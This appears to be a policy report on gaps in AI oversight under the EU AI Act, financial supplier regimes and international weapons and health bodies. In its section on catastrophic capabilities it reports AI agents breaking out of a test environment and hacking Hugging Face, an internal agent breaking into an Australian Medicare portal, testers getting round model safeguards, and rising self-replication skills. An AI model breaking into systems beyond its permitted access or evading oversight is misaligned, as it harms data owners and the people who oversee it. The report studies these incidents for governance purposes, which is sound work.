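The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models and for companies that make or use particular AI systems. A model's developer must document it and give the companies that build on it the information they need (Springlex, *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous capabilities and other large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Suppose the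 model in the example belongs to this group. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the duties on model developers.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The strictest rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and the safety of critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that other EU law requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of such a product.

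If one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises both. But the European Commission's *Article 75* lists exceptions for products covered by sector law and for critical infrastructure. A national authority would therefore still supervise a diagnostic device even if its maker had also trained the model inside it.

The AI Act treats medical devices and aircraft differently. Springlex's *Annex I List of union harmonisation legislation* lists medical device laws in Section A and civil aviation laws in Section B. A high-risk AI medical device must meet the requirements of the Act and of device law, although its maker can use one quality management system for both. For aircraft, most of the Act's requirements take effect only through aviation law, as with EASA's proposed rules.

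The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to give sector law a larger role. It lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for Section A products where the sector's law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The regulation also moved industrial machinery from Section A to Section B, and extended the duty to consider the Act's requirements to more parts of aviation law. The aviation approach spares manufacturers from proving similar things twice, but it provides no protection until the EU has written the sector's rules.

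Neither approach clearly covers the three tools in the example. A tool that only writes up conversations is probably not a medical device, because its maker does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment. The same test of intended use exempts many health chatbots. The flight-planning assistant runs in an office and is not part of a certified aircraft. The repair agent would be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The model developer's duties therefore matter more here than the product rules.

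### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The duties on models already apply, but the high-risk rules do not yet, because the amendments postponed them by sixteen months for listed uses and by a year for products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure |
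| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to develop them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and was relying on a voluntary code of practice.

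A further provision could delay the effect on tools like those in the example. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the amendments set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. If the developer replaces the model behind an otherwise unchanged product, the software company selling it could argue that the design has not changed, and a regulator could reasonably answer that the model is the most important part of the design.

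### Who could act the next morning

After the update, the developer must revise its documentation for the three software companies. The Act does not require it to warn them beforehand, or to tell the clinic, the airline or the operator anything. Developers that have signed the code of practice also promise to revise their risk reports to the AI Office when a change undermines the earlier assessment, but a switch to shorter answers seems unlikely to qualify. Aviation law separately requires the airline to manage changes that affect safety, but the airline can do this only if somebody tells it about them.

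Only the AI Office has an explicit power to test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask the developer for documents, and *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model through an API (a connection for other software) or by examining source code. The Office must first consult a board of member states, and it can evaluate the model only if the documents were insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk.

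National authorities can demand data and source code from the company that made a tool, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. That may reveal little if the underlying model runs on its developer's servers. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure usefully connects the two layers, but it will do little before the high-risk rules apply and may never help with the clinic's tool.

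Nobody clearly has the power to order the developer to restore last week's version. The European Commission comes closest. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But an omitted allergy and a closed airport might not amount to a systemic risk across the EU, and the Commission would hesitate to request the withdrawal of a model that thousands of other businesses use. The US government has also acted against particular models, under what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system.

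Irish aviation authorities could forbid the airline to use its assistant, and Polish authorities could order the operator to make its network safe, but each order would apply to only one deployer. If the developer knew what was wrong, it could undo the update for everyone within minutes.

It is also quite possible that nobody would connect the three failures. The maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, so even full reporting would send one report each to Portugal, Ireland and Poland. The developer must separately track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports. That duty could bring all three cases to one office, but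 a serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to health or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The nurse caught the mistake, the aircraft landed safely and the telephone network recovered, so the developer might not have to report any of them.

Aviation handles this better than most sectors, because EU law requires airlines to report many near misses as well as accidents. Irish authorities would probably learn about the low fuel, but the cause might be recorded on their form as a dispatcher's mistake. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers larger hospitals, airlines and network operators, and requires a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The Polish operator would probably report its outage, but the clinic and the airline might not think of a bad note or a bad flight plan as a cybersecurity matter.

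The developer is best placed to see the pattern if all three software companies complain and its support staff compare the complaints. It also has the most to lose from publicity.

### Repeated tests and failures with a common cause

The example exposes three problems. Sector rules bind the clinic, the airline and the operator, but only the developer can fix the model.

The regulators would also duplicate each other's work. Suppose each wants to be 95% confident that the model drops an exception from fewer than one in 1,000 long instructions. By the formula from the aviation example, each needs about 3,000 test cases without an omission, or 9,000 in all, and all three would have to repeat the tests after the next update. Much of this work would test the same basic ability. One shared test could establish whether the model tends to drop exceptions, but each regulator would still need its own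 cases on drug allergies, airport hours or repair procedures, because a model can handle medical text well and aviation text badly.

The AI Office could run the shared test because it has the necessary access. But its evaluations are meant to check compliance with the rules for models and to investigate systemic risks, not to supply routine results to aviation and health authorities.

The most dangerous of the three problems is that one fault can affect several sectors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose each tool has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three tools fail in the same month is 0.01³, or one in a million. If a tenth of each tool's faults come from the shared model and affect all three tools together, the chance is about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. That is a thousand times higher, but a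 regulator that examines only one tool would find a 1% failure rate in both cases.

The importance of this risk depends on how many developers supply the market. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs. Menlo has a financial interest in this market, which changes quickly, and its estimate does not separate hospitals, airlines and networks or show how many customers use the same version of a model. But if the estimate is even roughly right, many competing tools must depend on the same developer.

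### How financial regulators reach a shared supplier

Bank regulators had a similar problem with cloud computing. Many banks rent computers and software from the same few companies, and until recently regulators mostly had to oversee those companies through the banks. The EU and Britain have now given financial regulators direct powers over suppliers they consider critical.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European financial supervisory authorities used these registers to find out which suppliers the sector depended on, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law has four criteria for designating a supplier as critical: how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they use it for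 essential functions, and how hard it is to replace. On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a first list of 19 critical suppliers, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as a mix of cloud, data center, network and specialist financial technology companies.

A supplier on the list has to accept annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of European supervisors at about 30, which is few for 19 very large businesses, though national authorities also contribute staff. A foreign supplier must set up an EU subsidiary within a year so that regulators have a company there to deal with. Regulators can penalize a supplier that withholds information, but they can only recommend changes to its service. DORA's strongest pressure on suppliers comes through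 their customers, because national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the recommendations.

Britain began overseeing its first critical third parties on 13 July 2026. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise them jointly. The first four are companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They have to submit annual self-assessments, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can require them to test how they would cope with a disruption and to report incidents to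 regulators and affected firms. No such duty to tell affected customers covered the clinic, the airline or the network operator.

Neither the first EU list nor the first British one includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, but Britain chose them as cloud and technology suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that in July the committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might also need to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to make more designations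 over time.

Even if regulators designated the developer in the example, the regime would only partly address the problem. British oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, so it would not protect a clinic or an airline. It also deals mainly with disruption, but the model kept working that night, and a supplier could report perfect availability while its model's answers got worse. Health and aviation authorities could copy the registers more easily than the oversight regime. They have no comparable record of which models their hospitals and airlines depend on, and without one they would struggle to decide which developers are critical.

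### Whether contracts and liability are enough

Supporters of sectoral oversight reply, with good reason, that regulators do not need direct authority over a developer if its customers can set conditions. If a hospital or airline is responsible for what its tools do, it will refuse to buy a model without test results, notice of changes and the option of returning to the previous version. Its insurer may insist on the same terms. A developer that wants to sell to regulated industries will have to offer them, and no government has to create a new authority.

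The law already supports this approach in places. Article 25 of the AI Act, included in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this duty. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a revised EU product liability directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the maker of a faulty component as well as the maker of the finished product.

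Contracts could also have prevented much of the harm in the example. Leading developers already offer fixed versions of their models and usually announce in advance when they will withdraw one. If each software company had used a fixed version and tested the new one before switching, it might have found the missing exceptions. If the companies had switched on different dates, the others could have learned from the first failure. An old version may lack a security fix, but a hospital can weigh that risk in advance.

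A national health service or a large airline can negotiate, but a clinic has little bargaining power and usually has to accept standard terms from a software company that has itself accepted the developer's. Article 25 requires the written agreement only for high-risk systems, which probably excludes the clinic's tool. Near misses can reveal faults before anyone is hurt, but liability gives the developer little financial reason to act on them. The patient never took the penicillin and has no injury to claim for, and the product liability directive does not compensate an airline for a diversion.

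Finance is the best test of the argument because banks are rich, employ many lawyers and have long had to manage the risks of their suppliers. The EU and Britain still decided that regulators needed to oversee the largest suppliers directly, and left the banks' own duties in place. A bank can negotiate protection for itself, but it has little reason to pay to protect its competitors from the same failure. The Portuguese clinic has even less reason to warn a Polish network operator it has probably never heard of.

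## Catastrophic capabilities that no agency is charged with overseeing

Contracts and supplier oversight protect a model developer's customers but do little for third parties, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped someone make. Debate about frontier models concentrates on five dangers of this kind: help with biological weapons, chemical weapons, and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control. International bodies already work on the first four, but none has both the authority and the means to oversee the models, and no international body is responsible for the fifth.

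### Evidence that the capabilities exist

The first warnings about catastrophic capabilities came from AI developers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or similar weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology as a precaution, though it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies added filters to block dangerous answers.

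Developers set these thresholds themselves and decide when a model has crossed one. They could exaggerate a danger to make a product look powerful, or underrate one that would delay a release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, is a more independent source. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models had overtaken experts with doctorates on some biology and chemistry knowledge tests. It also found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a demanding virology experiment as those with only the internet. A person with a workable plan can still fail in the laboratory, so this result measures only part of the danger.

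The institute's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but the work was getting harder. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Safeguards of this quality would probably stop a casual user but only delay a determined one. They do not help once somebody has downloaded a model and removed them.

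In the institute's cyber security tests, models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one might be harder to break into. According to *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, partly because organizations have spent too little on their technology.

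For AI outside human control, the institute measured skills that a model would need in order to copy itself to other computers. Success rates on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, in simplified test environments. Real incidents followed. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as reported in SBS's *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?*

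### The nearest body for each hazard

WHO deals with disease, whatever its origin, while the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or acquire biological weapons or to help anyone else do so. The convention has 189 parties but no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Its support staff is a handful of officials in Geneva. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

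Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. A government could reasonably conclude that this includes stopping AI companies from selling a model that helps people make such weapons. However, each government interprets Article IV for itself, and nobody reviews its interpretation.

In 2001, governments gave up trying to negotiate inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Since 2022, a working group has been discussing how to strengthen the Convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification, scientific developments, and national implementation. After the group's August 2026 session, only five negotiating days remained, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a mechanism for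 reviewing science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained far apart on transfer controls, because some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how while others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

The final session, in Geneva in the week of 7 December 2026, has to agree on a report for the 2027 review conference. The draft recommendations include the science mechanism, and delegates are also discussing a path towards stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. A science mechanism could tell governments what AI models can do, but it would have to get that information from developers or national testers because the proposed body would review evidence. Even a full inspectorate would mainly visit laboratories and factories.

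OPCW has far stronger powers over chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including one designed by an AI model. OPCW inspectors routinely visit chemical plants, and a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, though no state has ever done so. In principle, that site could be an AI company's offices, but the inspectors would be looking for a breach of the Convention, and training a model with advanced chemistry capabilities is not a breach. OPCW's scientific advisers set up a working group on AI in 2025, which can advise members but cannot demand access to a model.

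The IAEA verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It could not easily test whether a model helps with weapon design, because its testers would need knowledge that nuclear states keep secret, and that knowledge could spread through an international staff. Instead, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic developed a filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. International testing of whether models help with biological weapons would face the same secrecy problem in a less severe form.

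ITU is the agency that comes closest to overseeing cyber attacks, because it writes security standards for networks and helps countries build computer emergency response teams. But in Resolution 130, ITU's main resolution on cyber security, its members chose to leave national defence, national security and cybercrime to states. Governments discuss how states should behave online in a separate UN process, which has no authority over AI developers.

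| Hazard | Nearest body | May it set rules for models? | May it test them? | May it act in an emergency? | May it reach the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | WHO; Biological Weapons Convention | WHO can issue guidance; the Convention leaves rules to states | No | WHO can warn and advise about disease; states can complain to the Security Council | Only through states |
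| Help with chemical weapons | OPCW | No, but states must outlaw weapons work | No | Yes, it can investigate an attack and help the victims | Only through states |
| Help with nuclear weapons | IAEA | No | No | Yes, for radiation emergencies and diverted material | Only through states |
| Large-scale cyber attack | ITU | Voluntary technical standards only | No | It can assist a country that asks | Developers may join, but ITU cannot give them orders |
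| AI outside human control | None | No | No | No | No |

### Why the rules start too late

These agencies and treaties deal with what comes after a model is trained. The IAEA tracks nuclear material, and the OPCW tracks chemicals and the plants that make them. The Biological Weapons Convention covers the conduct of states, and WHO mostly responds to consequences. But a model acquires a dangerous capability during training, when there may be no suspicious material, illegal factory or patient.

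The International Health Regulations illustrate the problem well because they are among the strongest emergency rules in the UN system and bind nearly every country. A government must assess a report of an urgent health event within 48 hours, considering whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the event meets any two of these criteria, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources. If the Director-General declares an international emergency, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding.

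Suppose a developer's testers discover that a new model gives unusually good help with a dangerous pathogen. The Regulations define an event as a case of disease or "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and the second half of that definition could be stretched to cover the model. But the Regulations don't require the developer to tell its government, and the four questions are hard to answer before anyone has fallen ill. If the government did notify WHO, WHO could offer advice but could not examine the model or delay its release. The Regulations would become useful if someone later used the model and people began to fall ill.

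WHO's newest treaty, the 2025 pandemic agreement, has a similar focus. WHO members are still negotiating an annex to it, which they want to finish by May 2027. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the annex would set up a system for sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic sequences, and the vaccines and drugs developed from them.

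The weapons treaties are also hard to apply to general-purpose models because they mostly define forbidden activities by purpose, since the same chemical can go into a pesticide or a weapon. A developer that improves its model's biology skills to sell it to drug companies has no hostile purpose, just as the developer of a general chatbot declares no medical purpose.

Governments could extend these treaties to training, but they would have to agree on which capabilities are dangerous and let somebody examine private companies' models. Until then, the developer mostly decides how to handle a discovery. Two events in 2026 showed how this works.

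### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November:

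- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public report security flaws.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's security staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the flaw was real.
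- Nine days after the email, the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute knew about the breach.

The Prime Minister's office therefore learned of the incident about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI accounted for 83 of those days, taking up to 54 to find and record the incident and another 29 to write to the agency. The Australian government's slow handling of the email was embarrassing but added much less delay.

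The Health Regulations require each country to have a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour. No comparable list of contacts exists for AI incidents, so OpenAI wrote to a public inbox. If the agent had broken into health systems in thirty countries, the company would have had to find an address for each one.

OpenAI also made the first judgment of how serious the breach was. In its email, it reported that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files, listed others and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Services Australia could check its own server but could not independently examine the agent, the agent's instructions or the other websites the agent had visited.

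No international body had a role in this. ITU does not investigate intrusions, and WHO has no authority over a health ministry's computers. The UN could give Prime Minister Anthony Albanese only publicity. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he raised the breach in a speech there and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

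Australia then turned to national law. Five agencies worked with the Prime Minister's department on a rapid review, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government is also weighing a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Other countries can copy the recommendations, but they cannot learn much from the investigation because the government has not published the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties.

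A reporting law would cover the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would do less about the 54 days before that, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them as critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

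Outsiders can find some of these cases. In September the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites of the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and several states, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. If investigators cannot tell whose agent broke in, the government does not know which company to question. A duty to report then protects the government only if the company responsible is honest and keeps good records.

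### The cryptographic results of November 2026

In the second event, which involved no malfunction, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography on 30 November that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions, which are easy to navigate with the right key and very hard without it. Two standards that use it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are meant to protect data against future quantum computers. Airlines, hospitals, banks and telephone companies will depend on such standards as they replace older encryption.

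The main result is an attack that would need a large quantum computer. Let n be the size of the blocks from which a lattice scheme is built. For a fixed number of blocks, the attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), ignoring constants. With logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this from 256⁸ (2⁶⁴) to 512⁹ (2⁸¹), while an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the blocks larger therefore adds far less protection than cryptographers had believed.

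The constants matter a great deal in practice because they grow with the number of blocks, and the two standards gain strength by adding blocks while n stays at 256. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Older attacks need much less computation than this one and are still far from feasible.

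The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Anthropic showed its results to several members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the company also informed the US government in advance. The panel advised organizations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and design systems to allow quick replacement of a broken method. The panel expected others to improve the attack.

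Outside specialists largely agreed. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains to engineers that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC told organizations to keep to their existing timetables. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards but urged a faster transition.

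This informal process gave companies a competent and fairly consistent answer within days of publication, faster than any UN agency could have. But Anthropic decided whom to tell and when, and no rule required it to tell anyone. CIRG has no legal mandate, so it can only urge AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

A second set of discoveries, still unpublished, put much more strain on the process. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not name the systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence and protects classified US networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

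The NCSC confirmed the next day that this discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published work. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, said that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Whitehouse stressed that such deadlines were not optional.

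Secrecy may well be right here, because details of a flaw in working encryption could help attackers before anyone has replaced it, but it leaves outsiders guessing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes experts inferring the affected methods from hints in the NSA's guidance, and fears that companies will rush their upgrades and cause failures. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that today's two main web encryption methods are affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

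A few AI companies, the US government, some of its allies and at least one internet company know something about the problem. Most ITU member states have no intelligence partnership through which the US would tell them, although their hospitals and airlines may use the same encryption. ITU publishes the X.509 certificate standard but has no right to learn whether the mathematics behind the certificates' signatures is still secure. NIST, a US agency, chooses cryptographic methods that much of the world then adopts.

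The sector agencies will probably face the problem later, as a deadline for changing software. Aircraft, medical devices and ships can stay in service for decades, and their owners may need a regulator's approval to change the software. ICAO and IMO could help by setting common dates for the change, which is well within their mandates. To set those dates, they need to know which methods are weak and how long the remaining ones will last.

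### How far control of physical steps can make up for the gap

Critics say this account exaggerates the gap because knowledge alone is not enough to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. A person also needs materials and equipment, which governments can control whichever model gave the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning to support their preference for defenses downstream of the model. The argument is good for some of the hazards but very weak for others.

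The argument that controls on materials limit the danger from AI is strongest for nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium and plutonium are extremely hard to make, the plants that produce them are large, and IAEA inspectors keep track of the material in most countries. Terrorists could not build a bomb without this material, even with excellent advice from an AI model. A model might be more useful to a government that already has a nuclear program, but such a government also has its own scientists. The lack of an international body to test AI models for nuclear capabilities is therefore a fairly small weakness.

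Existing oversight only partly covers chemical weapons. The OPCW's declarations and inspections, together with national export controls, make it difficult to produce large quantities unnoticed. They work less well against a small group that wants enough for one attack, because many ingredients have ordinary industrial uses and inspectors may never learn of a small workshop. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin in the 1990s and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway, though the cult's members included trained chemists and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force.

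For biology, the most promising control is DNA synthesis screening. Laboratories often order genetic material from manufacturers. Manufacturers that screen compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. Screening protects people whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and it requires no access to AI developers.

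Most countries leave the screening of DNA orders voluntary, so a customer refused by one company can look for another that does not screen. Some laboratories also have machines that make short pieces of DNA, which they therefore don't need to order. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could alter known toxins enough for some screening software to miss them. They alerted the software's makers before publishing, but the repaired software still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work.

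These gaps are reasons to make screening compulsory and keep improving it, which governments could do much sooner than they could agree on rules for training AI models. The physical step can be controlled, but as with training, no international body has the job of requiring screening or checking that companies comply. Screening also cannot stop somebody from misusing an organism that a laboratory already has.

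A cyber attack has no equivalent step, because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection and can copy a working attack at no cost. Defenders can repair software and keep backups, and ITU and the sector agencies can help most with this work. If the unpublished findings about encryption leaked, however, controlling materials would not protect a hospital. It would have to replace the weak encryption method before anyone exploited it, and even then an attacker who had recorded its traffic years earlier could read the old records.

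Even an AI outside human control needs chips and electricity, so its developer can switch it off as long as it runs in the developer's data center. But this helps only if someone knows there is a reason to do it. OpenAI controlled the computers that the Medicare agent ran on, yet it recorded the breach up to 54 days after it happened, and no outside body had the right to watch the agent while it worked.

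## Whether standards made by consensus can keep up with AI

Agencies could close some of these gaps by writing new standards, but most have to wait until their members agree. They usually work by consensus, adopting a text without a vote if no member formally objects. By the time members agree on a standard for AI, developers may have replaced the models it was written for.

### Measured speeds

Private bodies write many of the technical standards that governments rely on. ISO and IEC are federations of national standards institutes, and they have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. They define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not as unanimity. A final draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization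 should manage its AI.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing the standards that the European Commission requested under the AI Act. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company that follows it meets the matching legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because it starts from an organization's own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

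Amending a treaty takes longer than writing any of these standards. ICAO's members agreed in 2016 to enlarge its Council, but the amendment did not enter into force until 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International Civil Aviation Organization convenes Extraordinary Assembly* (2026).

| Process | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ITU Recommendation, fast approval | Last call to approval, if nobody sends a substantive comment | 4 weeks |
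| ITU Recommendation, ordinary approval | Consultation of governments to the study group's decision | At least 3 months |
| ICAO standard | Proposal to adoption, then to application | About 24 months, then about 8 more |
| First European AI standard (quality management) | Commission's request, May 2023, to publication, October 2026 | 41 months |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (AI terminology) | Start of work, 2018, to publication, July 2022 | About 4 years |
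| IMO code for autonomous ships | Start of the treaty review, 2018, to adoption, May 2026 | About 8 years |
| Amendment enlarging the ICAO Council | Agreement, October 2016, to entry into force, June 2026 | 9 years and 8 months |

The two ITU figures cover only the last step. Y.3172, ITU's framework for machine learning in networks, took about 19 months from the founding of its focus group in November 2017 to approval in June 2019. ICAO's process typically takes two years, though ICAO notes that the time varies with a proposal's nature and priority. In March 2026 its Council was due to adopt a new definition of "area navigation", according to the Council of the EU's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026). ICAO had consulted states about the definition in letter 23/57. The number suggests that the letter dates from 2023, so even a change of definition seems to have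 taken more than two years from consultation.

AI can change faster than standards made by consensus, as happened with ISO/IEC 22989. The standard defines the basic terms of AI and came out four months before ChatGPT. ISO and IEC then had to start work on an amendment to cover generative AI.

### What the doubling rate proves

The usual argument that such processes are too slow for AI rests on METR's measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double about 6.7 times in the 24 months that ICAO needs to adopt a standard, a roughly hundredfold increase. By month 32, when states would have to apply the standard, it would have doubled about 8.9 times, a roughly 470-fold increase.

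These results depend heavily on the exact rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a 10% change would turn the hundredfold increase into anything from 67-fold to 170-fold. The task lengths are much less certain than the doubling time, and a systematic error in the human times could shift those lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

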